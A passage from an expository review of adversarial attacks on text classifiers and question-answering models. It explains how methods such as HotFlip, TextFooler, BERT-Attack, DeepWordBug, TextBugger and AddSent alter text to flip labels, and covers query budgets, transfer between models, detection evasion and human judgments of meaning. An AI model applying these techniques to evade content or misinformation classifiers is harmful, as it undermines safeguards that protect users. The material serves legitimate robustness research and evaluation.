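The first part falls to zero once a wrong class outscores the correct one by the margin κ. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable the whole text is under a language model, and is used to calculate perplexity. R is BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text and averages the similarities, giving rare tokens more weight. It compares tokens using embeddings that vary with the surrounding text. The weights λ_lm and λ_sim set the penalties for lost fluency and lost meaning.

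After 100 rounds of optimisation, Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts from the finished distribution and stopped at the first one that the model misclassified. They attacked 1,000 texts per task. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under attack, in percent:

| Task | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 94.8 → 6.6 | 94.4 → 5.4 | 95.1 → 2.5 |
| DBPedia article topics | 99.2 → 5.2 | 99.1 → 7.6 | 99.2 → 7.1 |
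| Yelp reviews | 97.8 → 2.9 | 96.3 → 3.4 | 97.3 → 4.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.8 → 7.6 | 87.6 → 0.1 | 93.0 → 3.0 |

Texts drawn from a distribution optimised on GPT-2 also worked against BERT. They reduced its accuracy on AG News to 8.8 percent after an average of 107 queries, each of which returned only a label.

Despite these penalties, an attack can still change a text's meaning if doing so raises the wrong class's score enough. In a news item about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey, the attack changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and the second "Turkey" to "Barcelona". GPT-2's label changed from World to Business, but the altered item no longer reports the same news. Another item, about sales of personal computers, went from Science to Business after "PC Market" became "PC Index" and "personal computers" became "personal consumers". Many readers might also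 call that version business news, in which case it isn't an adversarial example. Without the fluency penalty, the results included strings such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

The attack can only replace tokens, since inserting or deleting one would change the number of rows in the table. Tokens can be pieces of words, so the altered text may split into different tokens when it goes back through the tokenizer. For example, "jui" and "cy" join into "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2 percent of tokens, and they measured accuracy after splitting the texts again.

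*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used the Gumbel-softmax on text, to train a separate network that proposes replacements. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) later applied it to pieces of words and penalized changes in a word's appearance and length.

### Where the estimates fail

HotFlip estimates the effect of swapping a token from the slope of the loss at the original text, so the estimate can be wrong if the slope changes on the way to the new token. Suppose the loss is 0.4 + 0.7t − 0.9t², where t goes from 0 at the original token to 1 at its replacement. The slope at the start is 0.7, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise from 0.4 to 1.1. The actual loss at t = 1 is 0.2, which means the swap has made the classifier more confident in the right answer.

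In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how often such errors matter in attacks on retrieval models, which find relevant passages for a search query. The swap with the best gradient score was actually the best only 9 percent of the time, though it was among the ten best 58 percent of the time. The rates may differ for classifiers, but attacks on them use the same approximation, which seems better suited to drawing up a shortlist of swaps than to making the final choice.

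Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, use it this way. At each position they take the 50 tokens with the highest estimates, calculate the true loss for each, and make a swap only if the loss rises. On four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, these swaps disrupted the output more than random tokens in the same positions, so the gradients still carry useful information. The experiments tested text prediction, so there were no classification labels to change.

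Another remedy is to limit how far each replacement can be from the current token. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) search for tokens that make language models malfunction. They attribute the errors in earlier gradient methods to replacements that lie too far from the original token. Their program considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, calculates exact values for the eight with the best estimates, and moves to the best of those. The drawback is that a single step can't reach a distant token, however effective it might be.

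Even when each swap is checked exactly, its effect can change when it is combined with others. Suppose two letter changes in "terrible" have estimated gains of 0.7 and 0.6. Together they may add little more than 0.7, because one misspelling can be enough to stop the network from recognising the word. HotFlip's beam search reduces this error by recalculating the gradients after every change. It can still discard a change that would have become useful later. When Ebrahimi and colleagues needed altered texts quickly for training, they skipped the recalculation and made all the top-scoring swaps at once.

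Guo and colleagues' attack adjusts all positions together, so it can account for interactions between them. However, it adjusts mixtures of tokens, and a mixture of "dull" and "slow" may fool the classifier when neither word does. They therefore sample repeatedly from the finished distribution and check each text.

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *TextGrad* that attackers should choose the positions and the replacements together, because the best place to make a change depends on which words are available there. Their attack gives each position a number between 0 and 1 for whether to change it, and gives each candidate word a weight. It optimises both sets of numbers using gradients, then samples from them to decide which positions to change and which words to use.

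A gradient can also mislead because someone has tampered with the model. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes sentiment classifiers altered so that their gradients point to unimportant words. On one of them, HotFlip first replaced very common words such as "the" and "of", and needed more changes to flip the label. On another, it typically wasted its first change on the first word of the text, and so needed only one extra change. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, so it is only weak evidence of robustness when a gradient attack fails or needs more changes.

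Access to gradients gives text attackers a smaller advantage than one might expect. Hou and colleagues compared attacks on a BERT classifier of short film-review sentences. Guo and colleagues' gradient-based attack succeeded on 85.7 percent of the sentences and took 11.44 seconds per sentence. TextFooler, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 82.8 percent in 1.03 seconds, and two other attacks without gradients reached 86.4 and 86.6 percent in less than two seconds. Hou and colleagues' own gradient-based attack, TextGrad, reached 93.5 percent in 3.65 seconds, and its altered sentences had the lowest perplexity of the group.

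## How are texts altered with only the model's answers?

Jia and Liang showed that an attacker without access to the model's gradients may need only a few queries. In the Super Bowl example, their AddSent attack changed the system's answer by adding a sentence about Jeff Dean.

### Adding a sentence that almost answers the question

AddSent writes most of its sentence without querying the victim model. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program first alters the question by replacing names and numbers with near neighbours in an embedding space, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types, in this case "Central Park". About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a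 statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar of this sentence, and three others reject versions that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the true answer. The attacker then tries each remaining version on the target model and keeps the most damaging one.

A second attack, AddAny, fills ten slots with words, ignoring grammar. For each slot, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the victim's expected score. With a ten-word question, one pass over the slots takes about 300 queries. The attack makes up to six passes and works on five word sequences at once from the fourth pass onwards, so a difficult case can take about 5,400 queries. The search relies on the victim's probabilities because changing one word seldom changes the answer.

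AddAny produces its sentences by querying the network repeatedly until the output changes. AddSent only chooses among at most five finished sentences, although Zhang and colleagues write that its sentences also come from this repeated querying.

On the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, the average score fell from 75.7 to 31.3 percent under AddSent and to 6.7 percent under AddAny. Adding a randomly chosen approved sentence, which requires no queries, still lowered it to about 43 percent. When AddSent caused an error, the system took its wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time.

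People's scores fell by 13.1 points under AddSent, compared with 3.4 points for a randomly chosen approved sentence. But AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions, which gives people several chances to make a mistake. Only 27.3 percent of their errors came from the added sentence.

Adding a sentence suits question answering because the paragraph still contains the right answer. In a review, an extra opinion can change the correct label, so most attacks on classifiers alter existing words instead.

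### Ranking words and replacing them

Most of these attacks begin by estimating how much the classifier relies on each word. The attacker deletes the words one at a time and records how far the confidence in the correct label y falls:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

The attacker then takes the highest-ranked word, lists possible replacements, filters out unsuitable ones and queries the victim with the rest. If one of them flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise the attacker keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

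*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) gives importance scores for words in the negative review "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". The highest are 14.1 for "movie", 13.1 for "not", 11.1 for "hate", 8.3 for "like" and 5.9 for "thrillers".

TextFooler would skip "not", because it leaves very common words unchanged, and start with "movie". Suppose the classifier is 90 percent confident that the review is negative, and the candidate replacements are "film", "flick" and "cinematic". A part-of-speech check removes "cinematic". If "film" lowers the confidence to 86 percent and "flick" lowers it to 72, the attacker keeps "flick" and moves on to "hate". Of the candidates for "hate", "hatred" fails the part-of-speech check, "loathe" lowers the confidence to 58 percent, and "dislike" lowers it to 41, which changes the label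 to positive. The altered review reads "I do not like this flick because I dislike thrillers". The attack has used 15 queries: one for the original, ten for the deletions and four for the replacements.

TextFooler refines this recipe in two ways. If deleting a word flips the label, the word's score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. A word whose deletion cuts "negative" from 90 to 30 percent and raises "positive" from 10 to 70 percent scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If several replacements flip the label, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

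Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking matters by choosing words at random while changing the same share of each text. With random choice, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3 percent on short film reviews and 80.8 percent on AG News, compared with 11.5 and 12.5 percent when the ranking was used.

An attacker who changes words in a poor order can partly make up for it by changing more of them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, reversed the usual order in an attack on an entailment classifier, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. The reversed attack still cut accuracy from 85.1 to 27.2 percent, but it changed 15 percent of the words. The attack in the normal order cut accuracy to 7.9 percent and changed 8.8 percent of the words.

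The ranking can also miss an effective change, because deleting a word and replacing it are different edits. In the review about thrillers, "because" has a score of −0.1, which puts it eighth out of ten, yet Ni and colleagues flip the label just by changing it to "as". Their attack repeatedly samples how many words to change, which ones, and what to replace them with, rather than working down a ranking. It then tries to restore some of the original words. They chose this example to illustrate their method, so we can't infer from it how often rankings miss such changes.

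### Misspelling the important words

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the highest-ranked words. The choice of letter hardly matters against a word-level classifier, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words. A random edit therefore almost always produces a string outside the dictionary, which the classifier maps to its single entry for unknown words.

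DeepWordBug can rank words in several ways. One replaces each word with the catch-all entry and measures the change. Others use the order in which a recurrent network reads. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the temporal tail score is

F("favorite restaurant") − F("restaurant"),

and the temporal head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my". Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce all the head scores in a single pass. But an attacker who sees only final answers would need a separate query for each partial text.

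Using the tail score and up to 30 character edits per text, DeepWordBug reduced a word-level LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68 percent across eight datasets. It reduced a character-level network's accuracy by at most about 48 percent, even though such a network has no catch-all entry for misspelt words.

Thirty edits is a generous limit for short texts. AG News items average about 41 words, so thirty substitutions, at one per word, could misspell nearly three quarters of an item. Changing random words under the same limit lowered the LSTM's accuracy on AG News only from 90.5 to 89.3 percent. Such heavy damage should probably have had a larger effect, so this baseline may overstate the benefit of ranking.

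TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues, chooses its edits more carefully. It first sends each sentence of a review to the victim separately and drops those whose label differs from that of the whole review. Starting with the sentence that gets the highest confidence, it then ranks the words by deletion. For each word it tries up to five changes:

- a space inside a short word, as in "aw ful"
- a missing letter, as in "folish"
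- two swapped letters, as in "fooilsh"
- a lookalike or neighbouring character, as in "fo0lish"
- a word with a similar embedding, as in "silly"

It keeps the change that lowers the confidence most, whereas DeepWordBug makes its edits without checking their effect.

Li, Ji and colleagues ran both attacks on ten sentiment services and models, using IMDB film reviews. TextBugger succeeded on 65.7 to 100 percent of the reviews, depending on the target, and DeepWordBug on 9.5 to 79.6 percent. On Amazon's service, TextBugger flipped the label of every review it tried by changing 1.2 percent of the words, or two to three words in an average review. Its success rate was also 100 percent against Microsoft's service, but 70.1 percent against Google's. The companies said they would fix the problem in their next versions, so these rates describe the services of 2018.

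TextBugger changed "no" to "No" in one review, and Li, Ji and colleagues report that this affected the prediction. They suspect that the classifier has separate embeddings for capitalised and uncapitalised words.

### Finding replacements that fit

Attacks that use real words get past spelling checkers, but they need a source of plausible replacements. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) combined such a source with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidate texts and repeatedly recombines the better ones.

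The genetic attack starts with 60 altered copies of the text. To alter a copy, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and finds up to eight replacements among those neighbours. A language model keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words, and the attack inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The copy with the highest probability of that label is kept for the next generation. The attack makes the other 59 by combining pairs of existing copies, taking each word at random from one or the other, and then replacing one more word. The search runs for up to 20 generations and changes at most 20 percent of a review.

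In one film review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made a few similar changes. The classifier's answer went from negative, with 78 percent confidence, to positive, with 59.8 percent.

Alzantot and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 97 percent of IMDB reviews, which they cut to 100 words, and on 70 percent of sentence pairs in an entailment task. A simpler search that made the same replacements one after another, without a population, succeeded on only 52 percent of the reviews. But it picked the words to replace at random, so the comparison doesn't show that using a population works better than ranking the words well.

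PWWS, by Ren and colleagues (2019), takes synonyms from WordNet and ranks words by "probability weighted word saliency". This score combines a word's importance with how much its best synonym lowers the probability of the correct label, which partly addresses the mismatch between deleting a word and replacing it. Ni and colleagues show an example in which PWWS changes three words of the review about thrillers without flipping its label. One change replaces "not" with "really", which is not a synonym, so the example is weak evidence about PWWS itself.

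TextFooler considers the 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings as replacements for a word. Jin and colleagues give the minimum cosine similarity as 0.7, whereas Morris and colleagues reported 0.5. A word's neighbours don't depend on the sentence it appears in, so the replacements are sometimes odd. In one sentence about a man who "shows" the ransom money, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify".

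BERT-Attack uses context to choose replacement words. BERT learned language by predicting hidden words, so it can propose words for any position in a text. But if the attacker hides "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore leave the original word visible, which brings the predictions closer to its meaning. One pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. When BERT splits a rare word into pieces, the attack combines candidates for the pieces and ranks the combinations by perplexity.

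The replacement words BERT predicts can be antonyms as well as synonyms, so Li, Ma and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attack sentiment classifiers. The remaining replacements can still sound strange, as when "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it".

| Attack | Source of replacements | Search | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Random letter edits | Ranks words, then edits down the list | Number of character edits |
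| TextBugger | Letter edits, lookalike characters, similar words | Ranks sentences and words, then keeps the best of up to five changes | Sentence similarity |
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted embeddings | Recombines a population of 60 texts | Word distance, language model, share of words changed |
| PWWS | WordNet | Ranks words by importance and effect of the best synonym | Only listed synonyms |
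| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | Ranks words, then replaces down the list | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions in context | Ranks words, then replaces down the list | Common words, antonyms, sentence similarity |

Jin and colleagues compare TextFooler's 99.7 percent success against an LSTM on IMDB with 97.0 percent for the genetic attack and 86.7 percent for TextBugger. They say all three attacks targeted the same model, but the two lower figures match those that the earlier papers reported for their own LSTMs. TextBugger's figure also comes from its white-box version, so the three numbers can't be used to rank the attacks.

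### The cost in queries

A greedy search that ranks the L words of a text, then tries K replacements for each word in ranked order, needs at most about L + K × L queries. For a 215-word review with 50 replacements per word, that is about 11,000. The attack usually stops much earlier. If it tries replacements for only m words, it needs about L + K × m queries. Against BERT, TextFooler changed about 6 percent of the words in reviews of this length, or 13 words, which gives an estimate of 215 + 50 × 13 = 865 queries. The measured average was 1,134. The estimate ignores the replacements that the filters remove and the words for which no replacement helped.

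The genetic attack tests about 60 × 4 = 240 replacements per generation and makes up to 60 more queries to score the population. Over 20 generations, this takes about 6,000 queries. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that reimplements many published attacks, uses the same population size and number of generations.

Li, Ma and colleagues compared three of the attacks on BERT classifiers. Each cell gives accuracy under attack in percent, followed by the average number of queries:

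| Attack | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 45.7; 6,493 | 31.0; 6,137 | 51; 3,495 |
| TextFooler | 13.6; 1,134 | 6.6; 743 | 12.5; 357 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4; 454 | 5.1; 273 | 10.6; 213 |

Clean accuracy was 90.9 percent on IMDB, 95.6 on Yelp and 94.2 on AG News. The genetic attack used the most queries and reduced accuracy the least, but its search method isn't necessarily worse. It chose from four replacements per word after filtering and could change only a limited share of the text, while TextFooler started with 50 replacements per word and changed 22 percent of the words in AG News items. The genetic attack's IMDB result also comes from only 50 reviews.

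Alzantot and colleagues' attack was also by far the slowest, taking 2,582 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack. They had reported an average of 43.5 seconds per successful attack, but with shortened reviews and a smaller victim model.

All of these attacks need confidence scores. If the model returns only a label, deleting one word usually doesn't change it, so the attacker can't rank the words. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the label. It selects 30 percent of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one by one, until the label flips. The resulting text fools the model but contains unnecessary changes, so the attack tests which original words it can put back without restoring the correct label. It puts these back in order, starting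 with those that bring the text closest to the original. A genetic algorithm then improves the result.

### Do altered texts fool other models?

A text altered to fool one model may also fool another. This is called transfer, and it would spare an attacker most queries to the target. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that attacks are much less effective on another model or dataset, but they give no figures. The original papers show that the size of the drop varies by attack.

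Synonym attacks on reviews transfer poorly between models. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one model and gave them to two others, which still classified 74.9 to 90.2 percent correctly. The highest figure was for BERT on reviews altered to fool a convolutional network, and was close to BERT's accuracy on the unaltered reviews. On the entailment task, accuracy was 49.4 to 67.7 percent, so more of the altered texts transferred. Li, Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with BERT-Attack, with accuracies of 71 to 87 percent on IMDB and 43 to 60 percent on entailment.

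DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred much better. Gao and colleagues gave texts altered for one LSTM to other LSTMs, including some with different embeddings, and accuracy fell from around 90 percent to between 20 and 50 percent. All of these networks lose the same information when a misspelling makes an important word unknown to them. DeepWordBug also uses all 30 of its allowed edits, while TextFooler stops as soon as the model it is attacking misclassifies the text, which may leave the text barely past that model's decision boundary. The survey also reviews DeepWordBug, but its conclusion fits the synonym attacks better.

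Jia and Liang's two attacks differ in a similar way. AddSent examples chosen to fool one version of a system called Match-LSTM reduced its score to 27.3 percent and the scores of three other systems to between 33.4 and 40.3 percent. AddAny examples tailored to the same version reduced its score to 7.6 percent but left the other three at 54.1 to 60.9 percent. AddSent exploits the systems' shared tendency to accept a sentence that resembles the question, whereas AddAny's word lists depend more on the quirks of a particular system.

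### Preparing replacements in advance

Newer attacks still rely on queries. Charmer, a character-level attack from 2024, uses them to find effective edits to individual characters. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) reduce the number of queries by building a dictionary of effective word substitutions from earlier data and applying it to new texts. They report a success rate of 99.70 percent against sentiment classifiers with an average of 27.49 queries, over 30 percent fewer than the closest competing attack. Deleting each word of a 215-word review in turn would take almost eight times that average before any word was replaced.

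Enhos and colleagues argue that large numbers of queries make an attack easier to detect, so using fewer would help an attacker stay unnoticed as well as cut costs. The average doesn't include the work of preparing the dictionary, which is worthwhile only if the attacker has many texts to alter. A dictionary for sentiment may also be little use against a news-topic classifier, which relies on different words.

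## Does the altered text keep its meaning for human readers?

A BERT classifier rated the line "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" as negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT switched to positive with 99.8 percent confidence. Morris and colleagues print this pair among ten randomly chosen attacks. The attack counts towards TextFooler's success rate, but the edit removed the complaint that the film is forgettable, so BERT's new answer may be correct.

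Suppose an attack changes a classifier's label on 90 of 100 reviews it had classified correctly, and human readers agree with the new label on 27 of those 90. The classifier is then wrong on 63 reviews, so the attack's 90% success rate overstates the classifier's weakness by almost half.

Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that an attack must leave the correct output unchanged, and that few of the works they reviewed took this into account. Most tests with people were tiny. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) reviewed the original evaluations of 15 attacks. Three evaluations involved no human participants, and eight involved between two and six. The original evaluation of TextFooler involved two.

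### How much of the meaning survives?

Morris and colleagues checked how well two attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack, stay within the four limits the researchers had proposed. They tested both attacks for meaning and grammar, but only TextFooler for suspicion. They left out overlap because a program can easily measure it.

To test whether the attacks preserved meaning, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten crowdworker ratings per example. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). Morris and colleagues set the minimum at 4 ("Agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one of TextFooler's failures, "a riveting and surprisingly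 romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's examples and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples.

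These ratings are much less favourable than those in the papers that introduced the attacks, and the wording of the question is probably one reason. Morris and colleagues warn that people who are asked how "similar" two texts are will give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, add that nobody bothers with the details when comparing two long documents. They therefore showed crowdworkers a short fragment with the changed word highlighted, and asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning:

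| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Changes rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE, like BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for each position. It came last of the four despite having the strictest sentence-similarity filter, because a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. The word pairs from PWWS averaged 3.83 when workers saw them without context, but the rating dropped when they could see the surrounding text, because WordNet's synonyms often belong to another sense of the word.

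Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every change in a text is acceptable:

share of valid attacks ≈ Σ_i p(i) · v^i

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and v is the share of single changes that people accept. With v = 0.24, 24 percent of attacks that change one word are valid, compared with 5.8 percent of those that change two words and 1.4 percent of those that change three. The totals came to about 4 percent for TextFooler and 1 percent for BAE, so Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

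I would not lean on that figure too heavily.

The formula treats the changes in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, since readers become less forgiving as the number of changes grows. But acceptable changes may also cluster in the same texts, which would make the true share higher than the estimate. The standard is also strict, because a single poor synonym disqualifies the whole attack, even if the review is still plainly negative.

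### What happens when the filters are tightened?

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but applied their stricter minimum similarities, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected any replacement that introduced an error LanguageTool could detect. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT, including two entailment datasets for which they collected no ratings:

| Dataset | Meaning rating (1–5) | Attack success rate |
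|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI entailment | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The word filter lowered the attack's success rate the most. Without it, success on IMDB went back up to 87.1 percent, compared with 45.0 percent without the sentence filter and 15.0 percent without the grammar check.

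The same experiment shows that the genetic attack had looked weaker than TextFooler only because TextFooler used more lenient filters. When both searches had to obey the same filters on short film reviews, the genetic search scored slightly higher, with 95.0 percent against TextFooler's 91.1 under the loose filters and 12.0 against 10.6 under the strict ones.

With minimum similarities of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, Hauser and colleagues measured attack success rates against BERT of 22.5 percent on AG News and 42.6 percent on Yelp. At 0.8 and 0.90, the rates were 7.5 and 11.1 percent. But the researchers point out that the stricter thresholds also throw out many replacements that people accepted. The lower rates therefore don't show that BERT withstands about nine in ten valid attacks.

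They also found a flaw in TextFooler's similarity check. After each replacement, it compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so a text can drift far from the original through small changes that each pass the check. Comparing with the original every time, at TextFooler's own thresholds, cut its success rate from 85.0 to 25.0 percent on AG News and from 90.5 to 49.2 percent on Yelp.

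All of these rates apply to one kind of search over single-word replacements. Morris and colleagues do not establish how BERT would handle whole-sentence paraphrases that keep the meaning and grammar.

Altered texts can score well on automatic measures without keeping their meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on such measures in a competition. In a sample of its altered texts, human judges decided that 7 percent kept the original meaning, 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The sample was unfavourable to the attack because 96 percent of it came from attacks on an adversarially trained model, which may take heavier edits to fool.

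### Does the correct label survive?

A change of meaning invalidates an attack on a classifier only if it changes the correct label. The phrase "a surprisingly romantic motorbike" is nonsense, but it is not obviously a complaint. Having people label the altered text is the more direct test.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this with 378 participants and over 3,000 texts, produced by nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five originals, one at a time. For each text, they said whether it was positive or negative and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

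| Text | Original label given | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA (an improved genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% |
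| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so BAE and CLARE often leave a review with no clear sentiment. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all draw their replacements from a language model's predictions. For the bottom four attacks, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

Readers mislabelled 28 percent of the altered texts and 11 percent of the originals, so the alterations raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points.

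TextFooler's result is compatible with its poor ratings for meaning, because a word change can reverse the meaning of a phrase without changing the sentiment of the whole review. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a review that calls a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier switched to positive. The altered phrase is praise when read alone, but readers of the review rated its sentiment 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

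In Mozes and colleagues' tests on IMDB reviews, 93 percent of the TextFooler examples that fooled the classifier kept their sentiment, compared with 86 percent for the genetic attack and 82 percent for BAE. TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99.4 percent of the reviews, so roughly 92 percent of its attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. These percentages are somewhat too high because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3, which were the most ambiguous.

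BAE's 82 percent is far above the 55.4 percent that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. Length may explain much of the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words and chose equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered ones, with up to 40 percent of the words changed. In Mozes and colleagues' study, BAE changed only 4 percent of the words in its successful, sentiment-preserving examples. Both studies used English reviews, so neither shows how often a changed word would alter the topic of a news item or the answer to an entailment question.

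An altered text can also change in meaning but keep its label. In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) insert phrases instead of swapping words. When two questions are paraphrases, they add the same phrase to both, so that "most people" becomes "most people whom I interviewed". The meaning of each question changes slightly, but the two are still paraphrases. Shao and colleagues report that people remained highly accurate on such examples, while the models' accuracy fell below chance.

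### Can people write better substitutions?

People might choose better synonyms than programs do. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews. The workers saw the classifier's confidence after every change, and colours showed which words most affected its prediction. They succeeded on 86 percent of the reviews when they could use any words, and on 48.8 percent when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

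Other people then rated the results and found that only 58 percent of the reviews that fooled the classifier kept their sentiment. The attacks were therefore valid on about 28 percent of all the reviews, far fewer than with TextFooler. The human-written examples that kept their sentiment did not differ significantly in naturalness from the machine-made ones.

However, the workers needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 per successful, sentiment-preserving example, compared with 515 for TextFooler. The workers' count excludes the queries used to produce the coloured highlights. It is also low partly because people can make few attempts in an hour or two, so a patient person could do better than 28 percent.

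### Must the changes go unnoticed?

Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers an even mix of original and TextFooler-altered sentences, averaging 20 words, and asked which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They caught 57 percent of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19 percent of the originals. These rates are close to what Dyrmishi and colleagues found with nine attacks. Under the tighter filters, accuracy fell to 58.8 percent.

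People in these studies knew that some texts had been altered, so ordinary readers would probably notice less. Even with that knowledge, Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants found only 45 percent of the changed words in the texts they suspected. Changes are even harder to spot in longer documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators with experience in academic writing looked for BERT-Attack's changes in research papers. They identified the altered papers at chance level and pointed to the right paragraph 8 percent of the time.

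Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors (44.6 percent) than of texts in which they saw none (73.0 percent), but this result may be backwards. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so a "yes" means that there are no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting errors, readers were actually more suspicious of ungrammatical texts. The figures for individual attacks fit this explanation. BERT-Attack has the lowest share of texts with reported errors but the highest share with errors added to the original, while CLARE has the highest share with reported errors but the lowest with added errors.

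A yes-or-no question also can't capture differences of degree. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) compare two altered versions of a review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One begins with "gaced", which could pass for a typing error. The other begins "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which hardly anyone would write. They collected ratings of how suspicious texts from four attacks looked, then trained a program to predict those ratings. An attacker could use the program to choose less suspicious wording.

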